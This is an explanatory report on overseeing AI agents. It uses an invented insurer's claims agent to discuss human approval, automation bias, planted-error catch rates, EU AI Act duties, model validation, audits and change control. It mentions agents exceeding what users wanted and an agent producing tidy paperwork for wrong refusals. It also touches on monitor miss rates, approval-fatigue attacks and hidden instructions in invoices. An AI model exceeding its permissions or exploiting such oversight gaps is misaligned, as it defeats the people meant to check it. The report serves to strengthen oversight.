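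At the insurer, the condition that adjusters reread every leak refusal could fail in this way. In the first week, they might overturn seven refusals. By the sixth week, they might be confirming every refusal within a few seconds, and the claims manager would report that the agent had improved. The board would see fewer overturned refusals and might remove the condition.

Erpenbach recommends that directors periodically check whether a system still performs the same function, carries the same risk and influences the same decisions as when the company approved it. A review board can do this in more detail. Before the meeting on 1 February, a member could compare the purpose in the register with a week of the agent's work, and have two other adjusters independently judge 50 of the confirmed refusals. The register already requires an earlier review if the model changes, but the insurer still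 needs rules for which changes require new approval.

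## Human approval of an agent's actions

Human approval means that a person allows or refuses an agent's proposed action before it takes effect. This is stricter than checking the action afterwards. When the invented insurer's review board allowed the claims agent to refuse leak claims, it required an adjuster to reread every refusal by the end of the next working day, but by then the customer may already have the refusal letter.

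### Approving, reviewing and supervising

An approver decides whether the agent may take each proposed action. A reviewer reads finished work, usually a sample. A supervisor watches the agent's work as a whole and can stop the agent. At the insurer, these might be an adjuster who approves a £4,000 payment for a roof, another who reads 40 of last week's refusals, and an engineer who watches the hourly total of payments.

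Only the approver can prevent an individual mistake, but every customer has to wait for that person's decision. The reviewer can work out which kinds of claim the agent gets wrong, but by then some customers have already lost money. The supervisor can react quickly if the agent refuses 500 claims in a day instead of 300, but will never notice a single wrongly refused claim.

Baum and colleagues think that neither approving every action nor reviewing patterns later is enough for agents. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for a research leader. Approving each reply would remove the reason for having the agent. A monthly review of patterns would come too late if the agent had sent unpublished results to a journalist. They therefore want people to set rules in advance that pick out the few cases that need approval.

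People who review finished work also miss some mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably find an agent's errors from its output alone, and that testers cannot list every sequence of actions in advance. It therefore recommends that people oversee the agent while it runs if an action is costly or irreversible.

### What an approver needs

An approver needs enough time to examine the proposal and access to the evidence behind it. According to AHA, a nurse at Intermountain Health noted that housekeeping staff had got a room ready, and in an AI summary of the record this became a statement that the care team had "cleaned the patient". Someone who saw only the summary would have had no reason to object, and neither would an adjuster who saw "gradual wear, excluded" without the plumber's report.

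The approver also needs the skill to recognise a mistake, and that skill can fade in someone who no longer handles claims. A refusal must stop the action, because an adjuster has no real authority if the agent can resubmit the same payment until another adjuster accepts it.

Refusing must also not put the approver at a disadvantage. If an approval takes one click but a refusal requires a ten-minute form, an adjuster with a daily target and two minutes for each proposal loses the time for five others with every refusal. The form has much the same effect as a manager telling the adjuster to approve doubtful claims. An approver without these conditions is likely to become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

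### Two minutes for each proposal

Suppose the insurer lets the agent prepare payments of £500 to £5,000, which one adjuster has to approve. The agent sends 225 proposals in a 7.5-hour day, so the adjuster has two minutes for each if they take no breaks. An adjuster who settles 20 claims a day has more than 22 minutes for each.

If 4 per cent of the proposals are faulty, the adjuster sees nine faulty ones that day. An adjuster who catches two thirds of them stops six and lets three through. If a faulty proposal overpays by £600 on average, the adjuster saves the insurer £3,600 a day and misses £1,800 in overpayments. The adjuster's work is worth paying for, but over 220 working days the adjuster still approves about 660 faulty payments.

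More time would help the adjuster catch only mistakes that can be detected from what the screen shows. If the agent has opened the policy of another customer with the same name, and the screen shows only the amount and the repair quote, the adjuster is no more likely to notice the mistake in ten minutes than in two.

A more accurate agent can also make the approver's job harder. If only 1 per cent of proposals were faulty, the adjuster would see about two a day among more than 220 sound ones. Baum and colleagues cite the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising automated systems, in which monitoring is the task people do worst over long periods because their attention drifts and they get used to odd signs. As the agent improves, the adjuster could therefore catch a smaller share of its mistakes, although fewer might get through in total.

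### Measuring the catch rate

The insurer can measure what share of faulty proposals its adjuster catches by planting errors it already knows about. Counting refusals is not enough, because it leaves out the faulty proposals that the adjuster approved. The claims team takes real mistakes from past files, such as a duplicate invoice or a misread exclusion, and builds invented claims around them. It mixes two of these a day into the real proposals for 30 working days. If the adjuster refuses 40 of the 60, the measured catch rate is 67 per cent.

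That rate also gives an estimate of how many real mistakes the adjuster missed. Suppose the adjuster refused 180 faulty real proposals in the same period. If those were two thirds of the total, there were 270 faulty proposals and the adjuster approved 90. With only 60 planted errors, however, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54 to 77 per cent, so the adjuster could have missed as few as 50 or as many as 150.

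The planted claims have to look like the others on the adjuster's screen, and the payment system has to block them even if the adjuster approves them. They should also be rare, because ten a day would double the number of faulty proposals and might keep the adjuster unusually alert. Choosing them is the hardest problem, because the team can plant only mistakes somebody has already found. Catching duplicate invoices is weak evidence that the adjuster would catch a kind of error the insurer has never noticed.

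Staff should know that the insurer plants errors, but not when. If the insurer disciplines the first adjuster who misses one, the others may start refusing anything slightly unusual. After a poor result, the claims manager should first look at the workload and the screen. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, also treats human review as a control that an organisation must test directly, because workload, missing information and badly placed approval steps can all weaken it.

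### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, even when there is evidence against it. People who have time to check an answer can still accept a wrong one because it came from a computer that is usually right.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people review an agent's actions before approving them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. The 1,053 paid professional testers in the experiment knew that researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run.

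The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. An automatic check, in which a second model judges each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Tiredness may explain the fall, but the testers who got through that many requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

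Combining the two checks would have stopped few more dangerous commands than the automatic check alone. The automatic check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers had refused only six of those, so adding a person after it would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. A person who saw only a few requests might have looked at them more carefully, but the experiment did not test this.

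Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make the automatic check the default in its product. The testers also had little to lose, because the code was not theirs. The experiment is good evidence that routine requests can make people careless, but it is a poor guide to how many faulty payments an experienced adjuster would catch.

Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who saw a long list of the agent's steps, with summaries in between, missed small errors that had large effects. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

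*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study with a similar result. Its 36 participants oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that had no visible signs. They had run general checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. An insurer that asks its approvers whether they feel in control will therefore learn little about how many mistakes they catch.

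Automation bias seems to be weaker among people who know the work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers, who judged matters they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work, and evidence of bias was also much weaker in the other studies of experts doing their real tasks. This is a reason to have adjusters, rather than temporary staff, approve claims.

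### Reading an approval rate

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's earlier page *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 per cent and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate does not prove that the people approving are careless. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful person should approve. The invented adjuster who catches two thirds of the faulty proposals refuses six out of 225, and so approves 97 per cent. A perfect adjuster would approve 96 per cent. One who refused six at random without reading any would also approve 97 per cent, but would stop a faulty payment only about once every four days. These approval rates are too similar to tell the three adjusters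 apart, but an organisation could do so by planting errors and counting how many each one catches.

Other figures from Anthropic make carelessness a more likely explanation. About 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off. These users had evidently decided that answering was not worth their time, though some may have been working on a machine where mistakes would do no harm.

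The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. This suggests that people pay attention when they have a real choice to make. It doesn't show that they are good at finding errors, because many of the rejected plans may have been reasonable but not to the user's liking. The insurer might do better to ask an adjuster once whether to refuse a claim as gradual wear than to ask for permission to open the file, save a note and send the letter.

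### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

A rule that requires human approval may do harm if people approve actions without checking them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on such oversight. Washington State, for instance, let public agencies use facial recognition in certain high-impact decisions only if people meaningfully reviewed the results.

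Green argues that such policies assume people can oversee an algorithm's decisions, although most research finds that they cannot do so reliably. The policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. They also let agencies and vendors pass the blame to junior staff. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public should be able to review and approve this justification before the agency uses the algorithm. Green does not conclude that governments should ban algorithms or leave decisions to them.

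The same criticism applies to the invented insurer's review board. It allowed the agent to refuse leak claims partly because an adjuster would reread each refusal, but nobody had measured how many wrong refusals the adjuster would notice. If the adjuster would notice only one in five, the check reassured the board but would leave most wrongly refused customers unprotected.

Green's view of people may be too pessimistic for skilled staff. The 2025 survey's findings on experts support this objection, although automation bias is only one reason oversight fails. Baum and colleagues accept that reacting to a system's decisions is a fragile form of oversight, but would also have people set the rules in advance. Green's criticism concerns people's judgement at the moment of a particular decision, so Green and Baum and colleagues disagree less than it first appears.

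An approver's value also depends on what the organisation would have done without one. If the insurer would have used the agent anyway, an adjuster who stops six of nine faulty payments is an improvement. If the adjuster's presence persuaded the board to accept an agent it would otherwise have rejected, the oversight rule contributed to the three faulty payments that get through. Green's argument is strongest in the second situation, and his remedy fits it well, because the board can ask for a measured catch rate before it relies on the adjuster.

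### The duties in EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that covers only some uses of AI. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias.

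Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The closest it comes is a rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend the system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk as defined in the Act.

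Neither article applies yet, although the Act entered into force in August 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The date is 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or parts of them. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

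Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the decision to name this one bias in the law and argue that the causes of the bias do not match how the Act divides duties between providers and deployers. At the invented insurer, a vendor could warn about automation bias in its manual, but the insurer sets the two minutes an adjuster gets for each proposal. Article 26 might be read to cover this, since an adjuster with too little time lacks "necessary support", but it sets no minimum. Awareness of the bias is also a modest requirement, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment might all have known about it and still clicked "approve".

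### Saving approval for the actions that matter

In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) called a human in the loop for every action "unlikely to be realistic" for agents that shop, pay and trade for people. Breeden suggested that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be needed. For trading, one possibility was a set of switches that would restrict or halt trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. Such switches are a form of supervision, which can work at speeds too fast for human approval.

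Whether the insurer can realistically have people approve every action depends on what counts as an action. Nine people could approve all 2,000 claims a day if they spent two minutes on each. If each claim takes six tool calls and a person has to approve every call, at two minutes each, the insurer needs more than 50 people, most of whom would spend the day approving requests to read files.

WellSpan Health, an American hospital group, has a person review every interaction its phone agent, ANNA, has with patients before giving the agent more autonomy. AHA reports that ANNA handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month in several languages, with no clinician taking part. The agent only contacts patients about missed care and monitors their safety. At two minutes a call, reviewing 140,000 calls a month would take about 31 people working full time.

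This is review rather than approval, because nobody can authorise each sentence of a live phone call. A reviewer who finds that the agent misunderstood a patient can ring back, but the patient has already heard what the agent said. The arrangement makes most sense as a way of gathering evidence while the agent's job is still narrow. AHA gives no figures for the errors reviewers found, so it is hard to judge whether they would notice a rare error among so many calls.

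Many organisations will instead want to reserve approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent platforms moving towards this. An agent pauses before a consequential action, gives a person structured information about it, and continues only after an explicit, recorded decision. The insurer might divide its agent's actions like this:

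| Action | If it is wrong | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a policy | Nothing changes yet | None at this step |
| Paying £340 to the account on the policy | A small loss, perhaps recoverable | Payment limits and a reviewed sample |
| Paying £4,000 for a roof | A large loss, perhaps not recoverable | Approval beforehand |
| Refusing a leak claim | The customer may give up | Approval before the letter goes out |
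| Deleting a customer's photographs | The evidence is gone | Approval, or no access at all |

An agent's refusal of an insurance claim needs human approval even though the insurer could still pay the claim later, because in practice a wrong refusal can be reversed only if somebody notices the mistake.

Anthropic's automatic check is similar. Claude Code can read files without asking, and edit files inside a project because the user can undo the changes. A second model judges most other actions, and the agent goes back to asking a person for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the check missed 17 per cent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses the automatic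 check for all his own code but reviews each action when the work affects other teams.

Reserving approval for selected cases gives the approver more time for each decision, but it helps only if the right cases are selected. Suppose the insurer's adjuster examines only 45 of the 225 proposals, for ten minutes each, and catches 90 per cent of the faulty ones among them. If the 45 include seven of the nine faulty proposals, the adjuster stops about six, as many as before, and 180 customers no longer have to wait. A random 45 would include about two faulty proposals, and the adjuster would stop fewer than two. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. A likely reason is that the second system's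 mistakes were easier to single out.

The amount of money is not enough on its own to decide which proposals the adjuster reviews, because a £450 refusal can harm a customer more than a £4,000 overpayment harms the insurer. The insurer can add other signs of risk, such as a new bank account, a blurred photograph or a plumber's report that omits how long the leak lasted. It should also send the adjuster a few random proposals from the remaining 180, because otherwise no one would review a faulty proposal that shows none of these signs.

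Attackers can also exploit an approval step. The Singapore Consensus describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that tire approvers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. A fraudster could send the insurer dozens of dull but genuine-looking claims before the one that matters. The adjuster's screen should therefore take the amount and the bank account directly from the payment request, not from the agent's description of it. The approval should cover only that exact payment, so the agent has to ask again if either detail changes.

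## Validation, monitoring and audit by independent staff

Independent assurance is testing, monitoring and audit by people who neither built the agent nor run it. When the invented insurer measured how many faulty payments its adjuster catches, the claims team chose which errors to plant. The team had a reason to pick easy ones, because a high catch rate makes it look good.

Many large organisations divide this work according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional body, revised in 2020. Operational staff control the risks of their own work from day to day. Risk and compliance staff set standards for them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors examine whether both groups do this properly. Auditors are usually employees too, but they report to the board of directors instead of to the managers they examine.

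At the insurer, each group would look at the agent's leak refusals differently:

| Who | What they try to find out | Evidence they need |
|---|---|---|
| Claims department and software team | Whether this week's refusals are right | Claim files, complaints, and the refusals that adjusters overturned |
| Risk staff | Whether the test before launch was hard enough, and whether the agent still does as well | Every test claim, including those the team left out, and a copy of the agent on which to try claims of their own |
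| Internal auditors | Whether the other two groups did what they told the directors, and whether it worked | Files the auditors pick themselves, system settings, bank records, and a record of what risk staff objected to |

Risk staff need the test claims themselves because a summary of the results would not have shown that the team left out blurred photographs. Auditors need some records that the agent did not write. If the bank sent 1,400 payments on Tuesday and the agent's log lists only 1,388, nobody can find the missing 12 by reading the log.

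### How many files an auditor has to read

An auditor used to examining people's work might read 25 claims. If the agent misreads an exclusion that affects 3 per cent of claims, the chance that a random sample of *n* claims contains at least one of these mistakes is 1 − 0.97^*n*. That is 53 per cent for 25 claims and 95 per cent for 100.

Auditors need larger samples to find rarer mistakes. If the agent wrongly refuses three of its 2,000 claims a day, an auditor would have to read a random sample of about 2,000 claims for a 95 per cent chance of finding one wrong refusal. If the auditor samples only refusals, of which one in 100 is wrong, about 300 are enough. At five minutes each, that takes 25 hours instead of 167.

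The auditor also has to recognise the mistake when they see it, which probably means borrowing an adjuster from another department. Simpler questions do not require sampling, because a short program can check all 40,000 claims from a month and list every one on which the agent paid more than £500.

### An early process for auditing AI

In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which set out an early and detailed process for companies to audit the AI systems they build. They borrowed from industries such as aerospace and medical devices, where engineers document a product's possible failures before anyone uses it.

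The audit has five stages. The auditors first establish what the system is for and whom it might harm. They then map who is involved in building it and collect documents such as descriptions of the model and its training data. Next they test the system, partly by trying to make it fail. Finally they compare the results with the company's stated principles, rank the risks and agree on what to fix. Raji and colleagues illustrated this with an invented consultancy and two invented projects, a tool for screening reports of child abuse and a photo booth that detects smiles. Because the examples are invented, the paper is not evidence that such audits prevent harm.

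Collecting documents might have protected the customer with the ruined ceiling, because an auditor who compared the agent's instructions with the full handbook could have seen that the sentence about weeks was missing. But the process was meant for companies that build their own systems, and the insurer cannot make its vendor provide a description of the training data. The process also concentrates on the period before launch, while an agent keeps acting for months afterwards.

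### How banks validate a model

Banks have been checking statistical models for longer than organisations have been checking AI agents. A bank might use a model to predict how many borrowers will fail to repay, and a bad prediction can cost it a lot of money. Validation means checking whether a model performs as expected and where it becomes unreliable. American regulators set out how to do this in 2011 and replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, which is shared with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

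Under the guidance, validation has three components. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2 per cent of a group of borrowers will default.

- To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data. They might object that the bank built it on people with salaries and now applies it to the self-employed.
- In outcomes analysis, they compare predictions with what happened. If 5 per cent defaulted, the model may need adjusting or rebuilding.
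- In ongoing monitoring, they watch for changes in customers, products or markets that could make a once-accurate model wrong.

Validation, monitoring and audit should be more thorough the more complex a model is and the more the organisation depends on it. The Federal Reserve also points out that a sound model can be risky if people use it for a purpose it was not designed for.

Validation usually comes before a model's first use. If a bank cannot wait, it should tell the people affected about the model's limitations, and might restrict its use or monitor it more closely. The insurer could do the same with an agent it needs urgently after a storm.

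The guidance also describes "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, independent experts with enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. A junior risk officer at the insurer may see what is wrong with a test but be unable to delay the launch. Internal auditors would generally judge whether the validation was rigorous rather than repeat it.

These methods only partly suit the claims agent. A bank can usually list the facts its default model uses and how much weight each has, but nobody at the insurer can trace how a language model got from "an old joint" to "gradual wear". At roundtables with the Bank of England in late 2025, several participants from banks and insurers said that traditional model validation would not be sustainable as agents spread, because it relies on understanding how inputs lead to outputs. Several suggested relying more on testing,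 monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do.

Outcomes are also harder to analyse. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays, but the insurer may never learn that a refusal was wrong unless it pays adjusters to decide the claim again.

### The gap in the American guidance

The April guidance updates the advice to large banks on models such as those that predict defaults, but it does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". They left each bank to work out suitable controls for these systems, including agents that can move money, through its own risk management.

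The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also announced that the regulators would ask for information "in the near future" on how banks manage model risk, including their use of AI agents.

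That request does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, though two related documents did. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes an FDIC request for information, but it concerns examinations of banks' technology in general. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026) covers a proposal, open for comment until 16 November, on how banks should oversee their suppliers.

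The OCC has meanwhile partly filled the gap on its own. On 4 November it issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of generative and agentic AI, according to The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026). The OCC (2026) groups the framework's 16 components under six headings, one of which, assurance, covers testing, records, suppliers, internal audit and independent challenge.

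The framework bases the strength of controls on the harm an agent could do, not on how advanced it is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. So the claims agent should get more independent validation than a research assistant running on a much better model.

The framework adds no new requirements either. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), notes that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. ("Super Intelligence" is the OCC's term for AI in general, following an executive order.) But examiners can still question banks about their agents. In October, Khaleej Times carried a Reuters report, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), that the three regulators were asking banks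 how they limit their agents, whether they can track and audit an agent's decisions, and how they would shut one down.

### More checking before launch than after

The best recent figures on what firms do come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA and published on 26 October. It had 196 respondents, of whom 105 answered in full. Among those who answered in full, 80 per cent had agents and mostly used them to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy.

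Lewis Silkin lists human approval, review before deployment and vendor checks among the widespread controls. Monitoring after launch was less common, as was leakage testing, which checks whether systems reveal confidential data.

One likely reason is that a team with a launch date wants permission to go ahead and will push for the test, while nobody is waiting for the monitoring results. Yet some faults can appear only after launch. Suppose that in February a national plumbing firm moves the length of the leak from the main text of its report form to a photo caption. If the agent overlooks captions, it will start to mishandle that firm's reports, and no test in December could have caught this.

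A few large firms reported many of the AI systems in the survey. The ten respondents with the most AI reported 43 per cent of all systems and 62 per cent of those that firms rated highly material, meaning that a failure would matter a great deal.

UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports on a survey of American health systems that the hospital group conducted with KLAS Research. Of the systems surveyed, 92 per cent evaluated vendors' AI tools before deploying them, but the evaluations ranged from formal protocols to small informal pilots. Only 44 per cent had a dedicated place to test such tools, and respondents did not agree on how to measure success.

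Just over two dozen leaders took part, so 44 per cent is about 11 organisations. UPMC also promotes its own platform for testing AI, which gives it an interest in finding that others lack one. I would trust the 92 per cent figure least, because any kind of evaluation counted as a test.

### Relying on the vendor's word

Vendor assurance is evidence that a vendor supplies about its own product, such as test results, certificates and answers to a customer's questions. In the UK survey, 81 per cent of firms relied on vendor assurance and contracts for their highly material third-party systems. Outside vendors supplied 53 per cent of all highly material systems.

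A vendor knows its model better than any customer does, so its test results are useful. But it ran those tests on its own examples, which do not include the insurer's handbook or the phrases a British plumber uses. A contract may let the insurer recover some money after a failure, but it does not show whether the agent is currently refusing valid claims.

The insurer could ask for the right to audit the vendor, but it has to do so before it signs. Lewis Silkin lists this right among the terms that firms increasingly focus on in negotiations. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes how the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted AI to help communities plan for disasters. Staff used an existing contract to meet their deadlines, and then could not require the vendor to test the system after the award.

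GAO examined 13 purchases of AI at four federal agencies, along with 44 contracts and agreements. Officials described a shortage of people who could judge what they were buying. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a team buying AI to assess benefit claims struggled to set criteria for choosing between vendors because it had too little technical expertise. That purchase closely resembles the insurer's. The Department of Defense first funded Maven, which looks for possible military targets in images, without clear requirements. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now runs Maven, learned that they could not hold vendors to account for their weekly deliveries. Maven's staff also gave several vendors small contracts to try their products before committing to larger purchases.

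The agencies also did not record some of what they learned. FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but did not document the problem, so colleagues elsewhere who used the same contract might not have known about it. GAO recommended that all four agencies collect such lessons systematically, and they agreed. The 13 purchases are not a representative sample, so they do not show how often AI purchases go wrong.

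### Testing an agent without seeing the model

The insurer cannot look inside the vendor's model, but it can give the agent claims and see what it does with them.

The vendor should not see the test claims beforehand, because it could adjust the model to do well on them. GAO cites White House budget office guidance that federal agencies should keep their test data from the vendor and make it as similar as possible to the data the system will process in use. For the insurer, this means testing on real past claims with the names changed, including claims with bad photographs.

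Risk staff can also test the agent by changing one detail of a claim at a time. If they blur the photographs in 100 leak claims, the agent should pass all 100 to an adjuster. If it refuses nine, they have found a fault without needing to know how the model works. They can test for unfair treatment in the same way, by changing only the customer's name or postcode.

Running the same claim many times is also useful. An agent that pays a claim 17 times out of 20 and refuses it the other three would probably pass a test that included the claim only once. The insurer should want to know that the agent might refuse the claim, especially when it is hard to tell whether the damage came from a burst pipe or a slow leak.

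Some tests hardly involve the model. An engineer can use a test copy of the agent's login to request £501 from the payment system and confirm that the system rejects it. Tests of letters need people to read them. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) describes a firm that used AI to reword its replies to complaints and first tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. The insurer could test in the same way whether customers understand from a refusal letter that they can ask for a person to look at the claim.

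The tests can continue after launch. The US General Services Administration runs a set of performance tests on leading models over time, partly to judge whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices. If the insurer reran the same 200 claims each week, it might notice a change in the model that the vendor had not mentioned.

With all these methods, testers find faults only in the cases they think of. Nobody at the insurer thought of "an old joint" until a customer's ceiling came down. Access to the model might not have helped, since no one there could have found that mistake by reading its billions of numbers. Access might, however, give the insurer better warning of changes and of weaknesses the vendor already knows about. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium discussed another problem that one firm's tests cannot settle. When many firms depend on the same few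 vendors, an update may cause trouble at all of them at once.

### Outside auditors for the companies that build AI

Some of those vendors may soon have outside auditors. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadlines put into practice voluntary commitments that the White House announced in September.

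Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are due to hire their auditors. Until the standards exist, two auditors could examine different things at two companies and both report that they found no problems.

An outside audit of its vendor would give the insurer better evidence than the vendor's own assurances. But an audit of internal controls covers how the vendor runs its business, so the insurer would still have to find out for itself how the model reads plumbers' reports.

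### Independence and inside knowledge

Outside auditors do not have to work with the claims manager next year, and nobody at the insurer decides whether they are promoted. They are not fully independent, though, because the insurer chooses them, pays them and can hire a more lenient firm next time.

External auditors know less than internal ones about how an organisation works in practice. An external auditor who reads in an insurer's handbook that adjusters telephone the builder about every repair quote will believe it, but an internal auditor who has worked there for ten years will know that they stopped doing so long ago. Raji and colleagues made a similar case for internal audits of AI, since outsiders can often examine only a system's outputs, while employees can see the code and the training data.

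According to the Federal Reserve, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. That seems right, because a separate department that understands nothing about leaks will approve systems it should reject. But the Federal Reserve also asks for enough independence to keep reviewers objective, and a reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch is unlikely to stay rigorous for long.

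The insurer does not need to find all these qualities in one person. An internal auditor could choose the questions, an adjuster from another department could judge the files, and an outside specialist could try to fool the agent with hidden instructions in an invoice. The hardest case is when the only risk officer who understands the agent also helped the claims team design the agent's test. That officer can explain the test to the auditors but should not decide whether it was good enough.

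### When an audit checks only the paperwork

An audit only checks paperwork if auditors confirm that a document exists without testing whether the control it describes works. For example, the review board requires an adjuster to reread each refused leak claim by the end of the next working day. An auditor picks 25 refusals, finds an adjuster's name and a date on all of them, and reports that the department meets the condition. The auditor would find the same names and dates if the adjusters had spent 12 seconds on each file, too little time to review it properly.

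Auditors have understandable reasons for checking documents rather than decisions. Documents are quick to check, and nobody disputes whether a date is there. Deciding whether a claim was rightly refused takes an experienced adjuster and may start an argument with the claims manager. According to The National Law Review, the FCA's examples of good practice include keeping human oversight meaningful instead of treating it as a box-ticking exercise, but meaningful oversight is much harder to audit than a completed checklist.

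AI agents make wrong decisions harder for auditors to find because their paperwork looks complete. A tired adjuster leaves gaps in a file, and auditors can see from those gaps where to look. An AI claims agent can write a tidy reason in the approved format for every refusal, even when the refusal is wrong.

Auditors can avoid this by repeating some of the work. They can have an adjuster decide 50 claims again without seeing the agent's answers. They can ask the engineer on duty, without warning, to stop all refusals of leak claims, then count how many refusal letters still go out. They can also ask risk staff which plan last changed because of their objections. If none has changed in the past year, either the plans were all sound or the objections had no effect.

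Such tests take longer than reading forms, so the auditors will cover fewer controls and should start with those that protect customers. The auditors still need the documents. Without the register's list of omitted passages, for example, they would have to compare the agent's instructions with the handbook line by line.

The auditors should close a finding only after they have repeated the test that produced it and got a better result. Suppose they report that adjusters are confirming refusals without reading them. The claims manager might issue a new procedure telling adjusters to read carefully and mark the matter as closed, even though adjusters still spend only 12 seconds on each refusal.

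## Introducing and updating agents in a working organisation

The review board at the invented insurer approved the claims agent as it was in December 2026. Suppose that in January the vendor offers a new version of the model. The insurer has to test it, approve it, release it and be able to go back to the old one. Change control is the set of rules for doing this. The adjusters' work may change too, for instance if the new version passes them twice as many claims. Preparing them for that is change management. (Software engineers often use "change management" for both.)

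Testing a new version of an agent and telling staff what has changed are separate tasks, and an organisation can do one well and the other badly. A new version of an insurer's claims agent might pass every test and still cause mistakes if nobody tells the adjusters that its notes on difficult claims no longer quote the plumber's report.

### What should trigger new approval

Legal advice published by Mondaq makes an agent's named owner responsible for approving significant changes. The size of a change is a poor guide to its significance, since the ceiling claim went wrong because of one missing sentence. A better test is whether the change could alter what the agent decides, what it can reach or whom it affects.

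| Change | Example at the insurer | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The vendor offers a newer model | The agent reads "an old joint" differently |
| New tool | The agent can book plumbers | It books one for a customer who only asked a question |
| New data source | The agent reads local weather records | It refuses a storm claim because the nearest weather station was 20 miles from the storm |
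| New instruction | The handbook gains an exclusion | The exclusion contradicts an older rule |
| New group of users | Insurance brokers can question the agent | It tells a broker about another broker's customer |

Not all of these changes need the full board's approval. The software team leader and an adjuster could approve a clearer sentence in a letter, while a tool that moves money should go back to the board. Small changes also add up, so the insurer might repeat the whole test after every ten.

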